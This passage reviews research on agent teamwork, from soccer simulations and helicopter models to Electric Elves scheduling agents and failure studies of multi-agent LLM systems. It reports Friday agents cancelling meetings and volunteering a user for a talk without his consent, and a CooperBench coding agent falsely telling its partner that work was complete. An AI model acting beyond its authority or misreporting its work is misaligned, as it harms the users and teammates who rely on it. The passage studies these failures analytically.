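Communication improved the 1997 team's average result by about one goal a game against Andhill97, the stronger opponent, and by about one and a half against CMUnited97, the weaker one. The team still lost to Andhill97 on average. The 1998 team showed no significant benefit from communication, even over about 230 games.

The researchers attribute the difference to what the players could find out for themselves. Players in the 1998 team calculated their own position and the ball's precisely, while those in the 1997 team made rough estimates that were often wrong. A defender in the 1997 team might not know whether the ball was far from the goal. A teammate standing at a known spot, such as the goal itself, could judge the distance and tell the others, but could no longer do so if it moved.

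The explanation fits the cost rule, because a report is less useful when teammates probably already know its contents. But the researchers reached it by analysing the games afterwards, and the two teams also differed in other ways, including how they divided up the field. A stronger test would have been to make the 1998 players' knowledge of their positions less precise and check whether messages became useful again.

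### What the designers had to supply

STEAM's general rules determine what agents do once an activity has terminated, but the designer has to specify the conditions that terminate it. A simulated pilot reports enemy tanks because the designer specified that they make the flight plan unachievable. If the pilot discovers a danger that matches none of these conditions and does not affect anyone's role, the rules don't make it tell the others. GRATE* had the same limitation.

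The designers also specified the relations between roles, who could substitute for whom, and the costs of messages and miscoordination. Tambe had begun to study whether agents could learn some of their teamwork. In initial experiments, agents that had dealt with the loss of a formation leader learned specific rules for taking the lead and announcing it. They could use these rules in familiar situations and fall back on STEAM's general rules in new ones.

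STEAM also simplifies teamwork by having the leader settle questions that a human team might disagree about, such as whether a route is impossible or what to do next. It has little protection against honest mistakes. When a pilot receives a report, the pseudo-code checks whether the reported fact would end the activity, but not whether it is true, so one pilot that misidentifies a tank could redirect the whole company.

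Tambe also did not test STEAM systematically with unreliable radios. The leader repeats a message that goes unanswered, which solves the specific failure he lists, but he leaves the general problem of uncertain channels to future work.

Another weakness of the cost rule is that it considers one decision at a time. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork in Persistent Teams*, Tambe and Zhang (2000) study teams that stay together for long periods. They warn that the communication a teamwork model selects as best for the moment can seriously harm the team's long-term goals. In their revised method, agents project the future team states that would follow from the selected action and from lower-cost or higher-cost variations on it, then compare how valuable those states would be to the team.

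## How far joint-intention communication falls short of the best possible

Tambe's helicopter tests could not show how much better a team might do with an ideal choice of messages, because nobody had worked out what the ideal was. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) tried to measure this gap in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. They treated teamwork as maximising a reward, rewrote the communication rules of GRATE* and STEAM in those terms, and compared both with policies that a computer had found.

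Their definition of a team requires much less than the one in joint intentions theory. A team is any set of agents that share one reward and have no private goals. Mutual belief has no value of its own in this account. A message is worth sending only if the change it makes to teammates' actions raises the shared reward by more than sending it lowers that reward.

### The model and its example

In the paper's example, two helicopters, Escort and Transport, cross enemy territory. Only Escort is heavily armed. An enemy radar unit stands at one of eight points on the route, and neither pilot knows which. Escort can destroy the radar once it reaches that point. Until Transport knows that Escort has done so, it has to fly close to the ground at half its normal speed.

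| Part of the model | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every condition the world could be in | The positions of both helicopters, and the radar's position or destruction |
| Actions | What each agent can do to the world, and how likely each result is | Escort can fly, destroy the radar or wait. Transport can fly low, fly normally or wait. |
| Observations | What each agent may perceive in each state, and how likely it is to perceive it | Transport may or may not see Escort destroy the radar. |
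| Messages | What each agent can send | Escort can send "clear" or nothing. Transport cannot send anything. |
| Beliefs | Everything an agent has observed and heard so far | Escort remembers where Transport was at each step. |
| Reward | One number per time step, the same for every agent | The team gains for each step that a helicopter spends at the destination and pays for each message. |

At each time step the agents observe the world, send any messages, take in what they have heard and then act. A policy fixes an agent's choice for every belief it could have. The value of a team's policies is the total reward they can be expected to earn over T steps:

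```
V  =  E[ R⁰ + R¹ + … + Rᵀ ]
```

Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and intact, and that all the agents know this. A single "clear" from Escort is therefore enough to create mutual belief.

### Jennings and STEAM as policies

Pynadath and Tambe write joint intentions theory into the model by treating the shared goal as a set of states in which the team has succeeded. They represent Jennings's agents as a policy of announcing success as soon as an agent believes the team has succeeded, and STEAM as a policy of announcing success only when its cost rule favours sending a message. Both policies are sincere, since an agent announces success only when it is certain. The paper doesn't model goals that become impossible or irrelevant, although the same method could cover them.

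Neither policy helps in two extreme cases. If every agent can see the whole state of the world, they all notice success together and form a mutual belief without sending a message. If sending messages carries no penalty, the agents can constantly tell each other everything. The theory is useful between these extremes, where agents see different things and communication carries a penalty.

The paper uses two standards of comparison. A *locally optimal* policy looks only at the moment when the first agent learns of the success, and compares speaking then with never speaking:

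```
Send if  E[reward if it sends now]  ≥  E[reward if it never sends]
```

STEAM's rule roughly approximates the locally optimal policy. It uses one number for the chance that teammates don't know something and another for the harm if they don't, while the locally optimal policy is computed from every past and future consistent with the agent's beliefs. A *globally optimal* policy is the best of all possible policies, including those in which an agent waits before deciding whether to speak.

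### Where reporting every success lost value

Pynadath and Tambe varied the price of a message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They varied observability, which governs how likely Transport is to see the radar destroyed, in the same way. For each combination they calculated how much reward a policy would lose compared with the locally optimal one:

| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
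| Always report (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low penalty for poor coordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty for poor coordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting did no better on average than never reporting. But the averages weight every combination equally, so they don't show which policy would do better in the conditions a real team usually faces.

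The always-report policy lost most when the penalty for sending a message was high and Transport was likely to see the explosion anyway. At the extreme, Escort incurred a penalty of 1 to report an explosion that Transport was certain to see. Silence did worst when the penalty was low and Transport was unlikely to see the explosion. Jennings had found that reporting reduced wasted effort, and the new results confirmed this over a broad range of conditions, but not all.

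STEAM usually followed whichever of the two simple policies was better. But for a given observability and penalty for sending a message, it either always reported or never did, even though the value of a report also depends on where the helicopters are. At the model's speeds, "clear" saves Transport about nine time steps if the radar was at the first possible point, but only about five if it was at the last. When the penalty was high, the locally optimal policy could therefore report early in the flight and stay silent later.

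Pynadath and Tambe recreated the conditions of a Transport mission in which the STEAM team had sent unnecessary messages, and found that what Tambe had treated as an exception was a general tendency. With a medium penalty for poor coordination and a high penalty for sending messages, STEAM sent too many messages whenever Transport was unlikely to see the explosion.

In many of the combinations, the locally optimal policy sent fewer than one message per flight on average. Escort sometimes kept quiet even though Transport might not know about the radar, so the team did better without establishing mutual belief. Following joint intentions theory therefore does not always maximise reward, although the theory was never presented as a way to do so.

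Under the globally optimal policy, when observability was high, Escort destroyed the radar, then waited one step and watched Transport before deciding whether to report. If Transport sped up, it had evidently seen the explosion and needed no message. If it was still flying low, Escort sent one. A search through all possible policies produced this strategy. It gained little, since the locally optimal policy did worse by only 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most.

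Silence does less harm in this example than it would in many real missions. An uninformed Transport still arrives, though late, whereas in the 1995 exercise a missing message left a whole company waiting indefinitely. Reporting every termination would probably have compared better if silence could have had that result. The example also has only one message to decide about, and no agent crashes or loses contact.

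### What it takes to compute an ideal policy

The locally optimal policy took less than five seconds to compute, and the globally optimal one took more than 150 minutes. This was for two helicopters and one radar, which can be arranged in 2,178 ways. Pynadath and Tambe also proved how hard the problem is in general. They asked whether a team has any policies that earn at least a given reward within a given number of steps, and classified the difficulty by what the agents can see and what messages cost:

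| Messages | Each agent sees the whole state | The agents' observations together reveal the state | Their observations together may not reveal it | The agents observe nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Available, possibly at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Each entry means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Computers can solve problems in P in time that grows moderately with the problem's size. No known method solves the hardest problems in NP or PSPACE that quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For the hardest problems in NEXP, mathematicians have proved that no such method exists.

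The difficulty arises because agents have seen different things. Suppose that at each of ten steps an agent makes one of two observations and then chooses between two actions. It could have 2,046 histories, and its policy needs an action for each. This gives 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, a number with 616 digits, for one agent in a very small world. A designer also can't find the best policy for each agent separately, because what one agent should do depends on what the others would do after histories it hasn't seen.

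Most of this difficulty disappears when sending messages carries no penalty. If every agent reports everything it observes, they all have the same history, and the team can plan like a single agent with many sensors. Sharing everything can't make the team worse off, because its members could always ignore a message. When messages carry a penalty, this argument fails, and in the worst case the problem is as hard as with no messages at all.

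Designers of large teams can't count on finding an ideal policy. Computing even the locally optimal decision can take time exponential in the number of steps, whereas STEAM's rule takes the same short time regardless of the mission's length. Pynadath and Tambe therefore concluded that STEAM could still be preferable for large problems, despite its losses. These complexity results describe the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier.

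### Coordinated attack

Assuming that every message arrives avoids the coordinated attack problem, which joint intentions theory had also set aside. Jim Gray formulated the problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem about distributed systems to be proved unsolvable.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and may be captured on the way.

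General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, and he realises that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never reach a point where both can safely attack.

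The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose some number of messages were enough. The general who sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other would have to attack even if the last message had not arrived, so one fewer message would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message. B would then have to attack without ever having heard of the plan, which is impossible, so no number of messages is enough.

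The generals fail because a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge that both are attacking, which means that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove that if any message may fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it. Some facts can become common knowledge without messages. With a shared clock, for example, it can become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

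No plan can guarantee even the weaker requirement that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. Guaranteed delivery isn't enough for common knowledge either, if its timing is uncertain. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver, who can't tell when it was sent, must allow for the sender's wait, and each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another second.

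These results concern knowledge, which must be true, while joint intentions theory requires only mutual belief. Two agents can believe that a message is common knowledge as soon as one sends it and the other receives it. Halpern and Moses consider such an assumption reasonable if the agents will never learn anything that contradicts it. But if the message is lost, the sender is wrong about what its partner believes.

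Retransmission makes this less likely. If the enemy captures one messenger in five, independently of the others, and A sends five messengers with the same order, the chance that all are captured is about one in 3,000. A can then attack at dawn if he no longer insists on certainty. Continued retransmission can also ensure that a message eventually arrives, as long as the channel doesn't fail permanently.

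A sender can use a timeout to decide when to stop waiting, but silence doesn't show whether the order or the reply was lost. But if delivery has a known time limit, the sender can be sure that the message has arrived once the limit has passed. If the message also states when it was sent and the latest time it can arrive, both sides can act when their own clocks show an agreed time. Halpern and Moses call the result timestamped common knowledge and consider it closer to what designers of real systems need.

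A message with an acknowledgement is usually enough to end a joint task, because agents rarely need to learn at exactly the same moment that the goal has ended. When a report arrived one cycle late in GRATE*, each agent lost a cycle of work. The generals in the coordinated attack problem need strict mutual belief to guarantee that they attack together, and one who attacks an hour before his colleague may lose his division.

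### Agreement before the match

Teams can also reduce their need for messages by agreeing on rules in advance. Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, did this for CMUnited-97, a team of simulated soccer players. They objected that theories such as joint intentions and SharedPlans rely on agents to negotiate before starting a team plan. Soccer players have little time for this, and in the simulator all 22 players shared one unreliable channel. A player could act every 100 milliseconds but hear only one message every 200 milliseconds. If everyone spoke as often as possible, each player would hear only one message in 42.

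The players could communicate freely before the match and at half-time, so Stone and Veloso gave them a "locker-room agreement" that defined the team's formations, the roles in each, and the set plays for common situations. It also specified, as signals to change formation, events that everyone could observe. The players could then change together without a message, much as the generals could have done with a clock and a plan made before they separated.

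Players still sent messages, but they never stopped to wait for one. Each message included the formation the sender believed the team was using and when the team had adopted it. A player who heard of a more recent change adopted it, and one who heard an outdated version corrected the sender. If a message called for several replies, the players answered after different delays so that they did not drown each other out. Two players might disagree for a while about which formation the team was using. Stone and Veloso accepted this and designed the players so that such disagreement would make their teamwork gradually worse instead of causing it to break down.

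CMUnited-97 reached the semi-finals of RoboCup-97 and outscored its opponents 67 goals to 9 over six games. But the STEAM-based team ISIS outscored CMUnited-97 on average in later tests, so these results don't show that prior agreement is better than STEAM. Stone and Veloso described their approach as complementary to teams that form for a particular task and keep communicating throughout.

In the following years, researchers increasingly used decision-theoretic planning, which calculates what a team should do from probabilities and rewards. It let them measure how far a rule fell short and find strategies that no designer had thought of, such as Escort's pause to watch Transport. But it requires the probabilities and rewards as inputs, and Pynadath and Tambe acknowledged that designers often don't know them. They pointed to methods that learn such models from large numbers of runs. CMUnited-97's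 players already used a learned procedure to choose where to pass, and later researchers trained whole teams to coordinate.

Prior agreement works only for agents that have had the chance to agree. Agents built by different designers may have to cooperate without shared formations or message formats. Research on this problem, known as ad hoc teamwork, studies how an agent can work out what unfamiliar partners are doing and adapt to them.

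A policy that only maximises reward has no equivalent of the older theory's obligations. If Escort calculates that sending "clear" isn't worthwhile, it breaks no commitment by staying silent, even if Transport then flies low all the way to the destination. Pynadath and Tambe's model also can't represent an agent that keeps quiet for its own benefit, because every agent in it has the same reward as the team.

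## Electric Elves: software agents that made commitments for people

The helicopters in Pynadath and Tambe's model reported their own observations. In Electric Elves, which went into daily use in June 2000, the two researchers and their colleagues gave software agents the harder job of reporting on people. An agent could commit its user to a meeting or a talk, but the user might be late, ignore the agent's messages or not want to take part.

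Electric Elves served a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each member had a personal agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday could reschedule a meeting if its user was running late and notify the other Fridays, which alerted their own users. The agents also held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, tracked visitors' flights and faxed lunch orders to restaurants. They located users through calendars, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and GPS outside it.

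### A team member that speaks for someone else

The agents coordinated through Teamcore, a descendant of STEAM. Teamcore gave each agent a companion program that recorded the agent's teams and commitments. These programs formed joint commitments to plans such as holding a meeting, and notified one another of anything that put a plan at risk.

Friday's role in a meeting was to ensure that its user arrived on time, but it had no way to make this happen. Often it could not determine whether the user intended to come. A helicopter pilot agent in STEAM could check its own state to determine that it had run out of ammunition, but Friday might have only the information that its user was still across town ten minutes before the start.

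Friday could ask its user, who usually knew more than it did. But *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their office computers and an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. While Friday waited, the other attendees might be sitting in the meeting room, but if it decided alone, it might tell them something false.

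### Learning when to act alone

At first, Friday learned from examples when to ask. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a prototype that built two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions derived from past cases. One tree used facts such as the number of attendees and the user's seniority and location to predict what the user would want to do about a meeting, such as delay it by five minutes. The other predicted whether the user would want Friday to act without asking. During training, Friday suggested an action in a dialogue box, and the user ticked a checkbox to indicate whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

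Five people tried the prototype for two weeks. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and he let it act alone. Another user tended to choose a different action each time. His agent kept making errors, and he gave it no autonomy. These results are based on 20 decisions from one user and 10 from the other.

When the tree's output was to ask the user and the user didn't answer, Friday waited indefinitely, while the other attendees gathered in the meeting room and heard nothing. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit. If the user had not replied by then, Friday took the action the first tree recommended.

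Once this version was running around the clock, it made four mistakes that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic. Tambe's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

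According to Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday had tried to ask its user before volunteering them, but the time limit expired and it followed an incorrect rule. In effect, it took the lack of a reply as permission. The five-minute limit was also much too short. Scerri and colleagues model replies as equally likely to arrive at any moment. On that assumption, about 37% of messages on an office computer and 92% of those on a handheld device would still be unanswered after five minutes. Questions about giving a talk had an average reply time of two days, so the limit would almost always expire first.

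The meeting with nearly 50 delays is a different kind of failure. Friday applied its rule correctly, and the others could learn of every change. But the delays added up to about four hours, and the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. Like STEAM's rule for sending messages, it evaluated each decision separately.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

The replacement planned several steps ahead. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence in which an agent can hand a decision to someone, take it back, or change the team's arrangements to make the decision less urgent. The sequence stops as soon as whoever has control decides.

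In the notation for these strategies, H means handing the decision to a human, A means letting the agent decide, and D means changing the arrangements, such as by postponing a meeting. When the old system asked a human, it always used H(5)A, which gave the human five minutes before the agent decided. A longer strategy, such as HDHA, postpones the meeting and gives the human another chance to decide before the agent does.

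To compare strategies, the researchers calculated the expected utility of each. For asking a human and taking the decision back at time T, the calculation is

```
EU(HA)  =  ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H − W(t)] dt
           + (chance of no reply by T) · [Q_A − W(T)]
```

P(t) describes how likely the human is to reply at time t. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of a decision by the human and by the agent, and W(t) is the harm to the team from waiting until t. The first line covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where none does. Postponing carries an immediate penalty but returns W to the value it would have had earlier.

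Scerri and colleagues prove that no single strategy is best in all circumstances. An agent should take a decision back from the human once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's better judgement. In their example, postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer or can't be reached.

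Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a method that finds the best action for every situation by calculating what each action could lead to. The process for a single meeting covered 2,800 situations. It penalised Friday for keeping attendees waiting, rescheduling and interrupting the user, and it effectively ruled out a fourth postponement.

Chalupsky and colleagues give one policy that this method produced. Suppose the meeting is at 3:00 and the user has not arrived by 2:55. Friday asks him whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without him, and would pass on his decision. At 3:00 he has neither arrived nor answered, but Friday keeps waiting because he may still do either. At 3:05 Friday delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

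The others now know that they have until 3:15. Friday still can't tell whether its user is coming, but the meeting is once again ten minutes away, so Friday has more time to find out. It has also avoided a cancellation, which would be disruptive if the user were on his way up the stairs.

The table gives the expected utilities that Scerri and colleagues calculated for cases where the user stays in one place. The user is an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting.

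| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides at once | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides | What Friday's policy specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, decide |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
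| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

Asking and then waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the best case and millions of times worse in some other cases. The scores are this extreme because of an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, but the ranking matches what happened when the first version of Friday left people sitting in a meeting room.

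Scerri and colleagues find that these calculations closely match Friday's behaviour if one ignores the postponements at the start of some sequences. But those postponements mattered to the other attendees. In four of the six cases, the policy moved the meeting twice before Friday had asked its user anything.

### Seven months of use

The group used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running at a time. Chalupsky and colleagues count 1,128 monitored meetings. Agents rescheduled 230 of them automatically, and people rescheduled another 55. Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 monitored meetings over the seven months and say that most users had about half of theirs delayed or cancelled. The totals do not match, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but both papers show that agents often acted without people, who also stepped in often.

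The agents also chose the speaker in six of the eight auctions that Chalupsky and colleagues list. In one, they chose a speaker after only four of the nine members had bid. In another, the winner's bid described him as willing but not capable. People chose the speaker in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor.

The researchers had foreseen a need for this kind of intervention. In an example from the Barcelona paper, two junior members volunteer for a demonstration and the team accepts them, but the head of department wants someone more senior. Each volunteer's decision is sensible, but the team's choice is wrong from the department's point of view.

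After the change to planned strategies, the agents never repeated the four dramatic mistakes. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. Members sent each other far fewer emails about being late and spent less time waiting in meeting rooms.

This is encouraging evidence from real use, but the users belonged to the research group that built the agents, so they may have been unusually tolerant. No comparable group worked without the agents over the same months. The planning method also assumed that a user who replied was always right. Someone who asked for a 15-minute delay and then took half an hour would have violated that assumption.

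Planning was not always necessary. Conditions varied little between auctions, and the researchers found that three lines of code could replace the whole decision process for auctions. The code gave the human team leader a period to choose, after which the agent chose. It closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the original process.

Each Friday also treated a decision as if it were the only one its user faced. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a person handed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) later considered a setting where this matters more, with a few people and many unmanned aircraft. In their design, a software agent moves around the group and either gets a human's input or makes the decision itself.

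### Whose commitment it was

The reporting commitment applies only once a member has concluded that the goal is over, but Friday often had to act before it could conclude anything. At 3:00 in the example above, it had not concluded that its user would miss the meeting, so the theory did not require it to report anything, even though the others were already losing time. The postponement at 3:05 gave them useful information before anyone knew whether the user would miss the meeting. STEAM's threat warnings also conveyed uncertain information, but the postponement changed the plan as well, so that the team could wait to find out without losing as much time.

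The unwanted presentation is harder to fit into the theory. Suppose the team asks for a speaker, Friday offers Tambe, and the team accepts. This exchange would create a joint persistent goal between agents that speak for themselves. Here the agents may well share the goal that Tambe give the talk, but Tambe, the only one who can give it, does not. Smith and Cohen's assumption of sincerity doesn't help, because Friday wrongly predicted Tambe's wishes without trying to deceive anyone.

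On Gilbert's account, Tambe would not seem to owe the group a talk either, because he had never expressed his readiness to give one. Singh's social commitments come closer to fitting the situation, because a record could list Tambe as the debtor even though Friday had made the offer. But a system that kept such records would also need a rule for when an agent may commit its principal. The prototype's tick-box was a poor rule because the user ticked it for a particular case, and the software had to guess how far the permission extended.

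Scerri and colleagues later let users set limits directly. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user could also require Friday to consult him five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others anything about whether he would attend. Friday then could not revise what it had said on his behalf without giving him a chance to speak for himself. Each user set fewer than ten limits, and the planning method still made most decisions.

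In a retrospective also titled *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall that they designed the project to study coordination among software agents and were surprised by the questions it raised about autonomy, privacy and social norms in the office. Users felt they had less privacy when their agents continually posted their locations on a web page. Some began arriving for meetings a minute or two early, in case their agents decided they were late and announced a delay.

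## Failures of multi-agent language-model systems read as broken team commitments

In Electric Elves, a companion program recorded each agent's commitments and notified the other agents when a commitment was at risk. Systems that combine several language models usually lack such a program. A developer assigns each agent a role in a prompt, such as programmer or tester, and the agents exchange messages in ordinary language. If one agent detects that a plan won't work, no rule requires it to notify the others.

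Multi-agent language-model systems often fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven of them in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and identified 14 types of failure. They drew their list from observing actual runs, as Tambe did with his list of helicopter failures. Because they did not base it on a theory of teamwork, it gives some idea of how many of these failures joint intentions theory can explain.

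### Labelling what went wrong

Some of the seven systems imitate a software company. In ChatDev, for example, agents play the people who design, write and test a program. In others, one agent directs specialists. HyperAgent has a planner with three assistants that search, edit and run code. In the AppWorld system, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify.

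Cemri and colleagues chose tasks that the systems were meant to handle. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude-3 models, failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. Each system's rate depends on the tasks it was given, and these differed, so the rates don't show which system was best. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may fail less often or with a different mix of failures.

Annotators read over 150 traces from five systems. Each trace contained everything the agents wrote and did during a run, and the average length was more than 15,000 lines. The annotators had no fixed hypotheses and noted whatever seemed to go wrong. They grouped their notes into failure modes and continued until further traces produced no new ones.

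Three annotators then independently labelled the same five traces. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They discussed their differences, rewrote, merged and split the definitions, and tried again with new traces. After three rounds and 15 traces, they reported a kappa of 0.88.

This shows that people who had developed the definitions together could apply them consistently, but not that the labels identify causes. An automatic annotator based on OpenAI's o1 model agreed with the human experts at 0.77. Agreement was 0.79 for the two systems not used to build the list.

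Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair some of the systems by clarifying the agents' roles and changing how they were organised. ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points, which was five more working programs on a test set of only 32 tasks. It still failed on more than half of them. Cemri and colleagues concluded that many failures come from how a system is organised, and conjectured that better models alone would not remove them all.

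### A test for a breach

A failure can count as a breach of a team commitment if three things are true of the agent responsible:

- It had accepted a goal that it shared with other agents.
- It had evidence of the goal's status, or of something else that the others needed.
- It did not pass this on.

A reader can check all three against a trace. Agents seldom formally accept a request, but an agent that starts the requested work has accepted it in practice. "Evidence" means text that the agent had received, such as a tool result or a page of documentation. It is an imperfect substitute for the "belief" of the original theory, because an agent can receive a text and fail to take it in.

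If the agent withheld the fact that a shared goal had ended, it broke the reporting commitment. As earlier sections described, team members also have to form the commitment properly, keep track of one another's roles and share information before the goal ends. Some failures break one of these requirements without exactly fitting this test. For instance, an agent that ignores a colleague's message has withheld nothing, but the team still lacks the mutual belief that the message was meant to create.

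The table applies these distinctions to the 14 modes. The verdicts do not come from Cemri and colleagues. The shares come from the April 2025 version of their paper, which covers more than 200 traces (a later version covers 1,642). The shares add up to 100%, so each is a share of all the failures found, and a single run may contain several failures.

| Failure mode | Share | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
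| Withholding information | 1.66% | Breach of the reporting commitment | The agent has something the others need and doesn't send it. If this does not show that a goal is over, the breach is one of information sharing. |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 11.65% | Breach of another requirement: forming the commitment | The agent takes on a task that is unclear and doesn't point this out. |
| Ending too early | 7.82% | Breach of another requirement: stopping together | The work stops before the agents have established that the goal is met. |
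| Missing or incomplete checks | 6.82% | Breach of another requirement: role monitoring | Nobody properly finds out whether a member has done its part. |
| Disobeying the assigned role | 0.50% | Breach of another requirement: role monitoring | An agent behaves as if it had a colleague's role. |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% | Breach of another requirement: information sharing | The sender reports, but the receiver takes no notice. |
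| Repeating steps | 17.14% | Plain error | The agent redoes finished work but conceals nothing. |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.98% | Plain error | The agent works out one thing and does another. If it had promised the others to do the first, this could be a breach. |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | 10.98% | Plain error | The agent gets the work wrong. |
| Not recognising when to stop | 9.82% | Plain error | No agent has noticed that the work is over, so none has anything to report. |
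| Drifting off the task | 7.15% | Plain error | The agent loses sight of the goal without deciding to drop it. |
| Checking incorrectly | 6.66% | Plain error | The agent checks the work, reaches the wrong conclusion and reports it sincerely. |
| Losing the conversation history | 3.33% | Plain error | The agent cannot pass on what it no longer has. |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.33% | Plain error | The agents lose their progress through a malfunction. |

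On these verdicts, at most 1.66% of the failures breach the reporting commitment, about 27% breach some other requirement of teamwork, and about 71% are plain errors. GRATE* had already shown that a duty to report doesn't help until a member notices something, and in almost 10% of the failures here, the agents didn't recognise when to stop.

But the 1.66% figure is probably too low. To spot withheld information, an annotator has to compare what an agent read with what it sent, possibly thousands of lines later. Other labels may also cover silent breaches. If an agent leaves out a required feature, annotators label the failure as disobeying the task's requirements, whether the agent overlooked the feature or found that it couldn't build it and didn't report it.

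Breaches of the reporting commitment could account for at most about 34% of the failures. This upper limit assumes that every case of disobeying the requirements, drifting off the task or acting against its own reasoning involved an agent that had evidence of the problem and said nothing. The true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third, and someone would have to reread the traces for such cases to find out.

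### A failed login and a missing check

In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, from the AppWorld system, the supervisor needed a phone agent to log in to an account and supplied a username in the wrong format. The phone agent had access to the service's username requirements but did not explain them, and the supervisor did not ask about them. After several failed attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

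The phone agent had accepted the task and had the information that would have solved the problem, but it didn't pass this on. The supervisor already knew that the logins were failing, though not why. The phone agent therefore failed to share information but didn't break the reporting commitment. STEAM's designers had the same problem with the tank's coordinates.

The supervisor failed to ask for clarification, so this short exchange contains two of the 14 failure modes. Either agent could have prevented the task from failing by sending one message.

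The other trace comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents. Two agents received separate copies of the same software, and each was asked to add a different feature. They could message each other at any time but could not see each other's files. After the agents finished, the researchers merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

In this run, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104, at the start of a function. It later told its partner that the work was complete and marked it with a tick. The partner relied on this, but the merged program did not contain the check.

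The promise shows that the agent had accepted the work. Assuming the check was missing from its own copy rather than lost in the merge, the agent could have opened the file and seen that the work was unfinished. Yet it misled its partner by saying the work was done. Smyth and colleagues would call this overclaiming.

Joint intentions theory does not handle this trace well. If the agent sincerely but wrongly believed it had added the check, the pair's commitment to this part of the work ended normally once the partner accepted the report. Singh's social commitments give a clearer result, because the agent promised its partner a specific change and didn't deliver it, regardless of what it believed.

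### Incompetence or disloyalty

An engineer might object to calling either of these a breach. The phone agent may never have connected the username rule with the failed logins, and the coding agent may have lost track of its edits. On this view, the test labels incompetence as disloyalty and could encourage the wrong remedy, since telling a model to be a better teammate won't correct a misunderstanding of the problem.

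The objection is right that having evidence for something is different from believing it. Joint intentions theory would not require an agent to report a fact it had failed to grasp, so the test counts as breaches some cases that the theory would excuse. But calling a failure a breach in this sense does not attribute a motive to the agent. When a simulated commander flew home without its company, Tambe looked for the rule missing from the software.

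Developers could often tell which problem they have by questioning the agent. For example, they could stop the phone agent after a failed login, keep everything it had read so far, and ask it what kind of username the service requires. A correct answer would show that the agent could use the information when asked but did not volunteer it. A wrong answer would suggest that it had not understood the information, which no rule about reporting would fix. Cemri and colleagues' labels do not separate these two cases.

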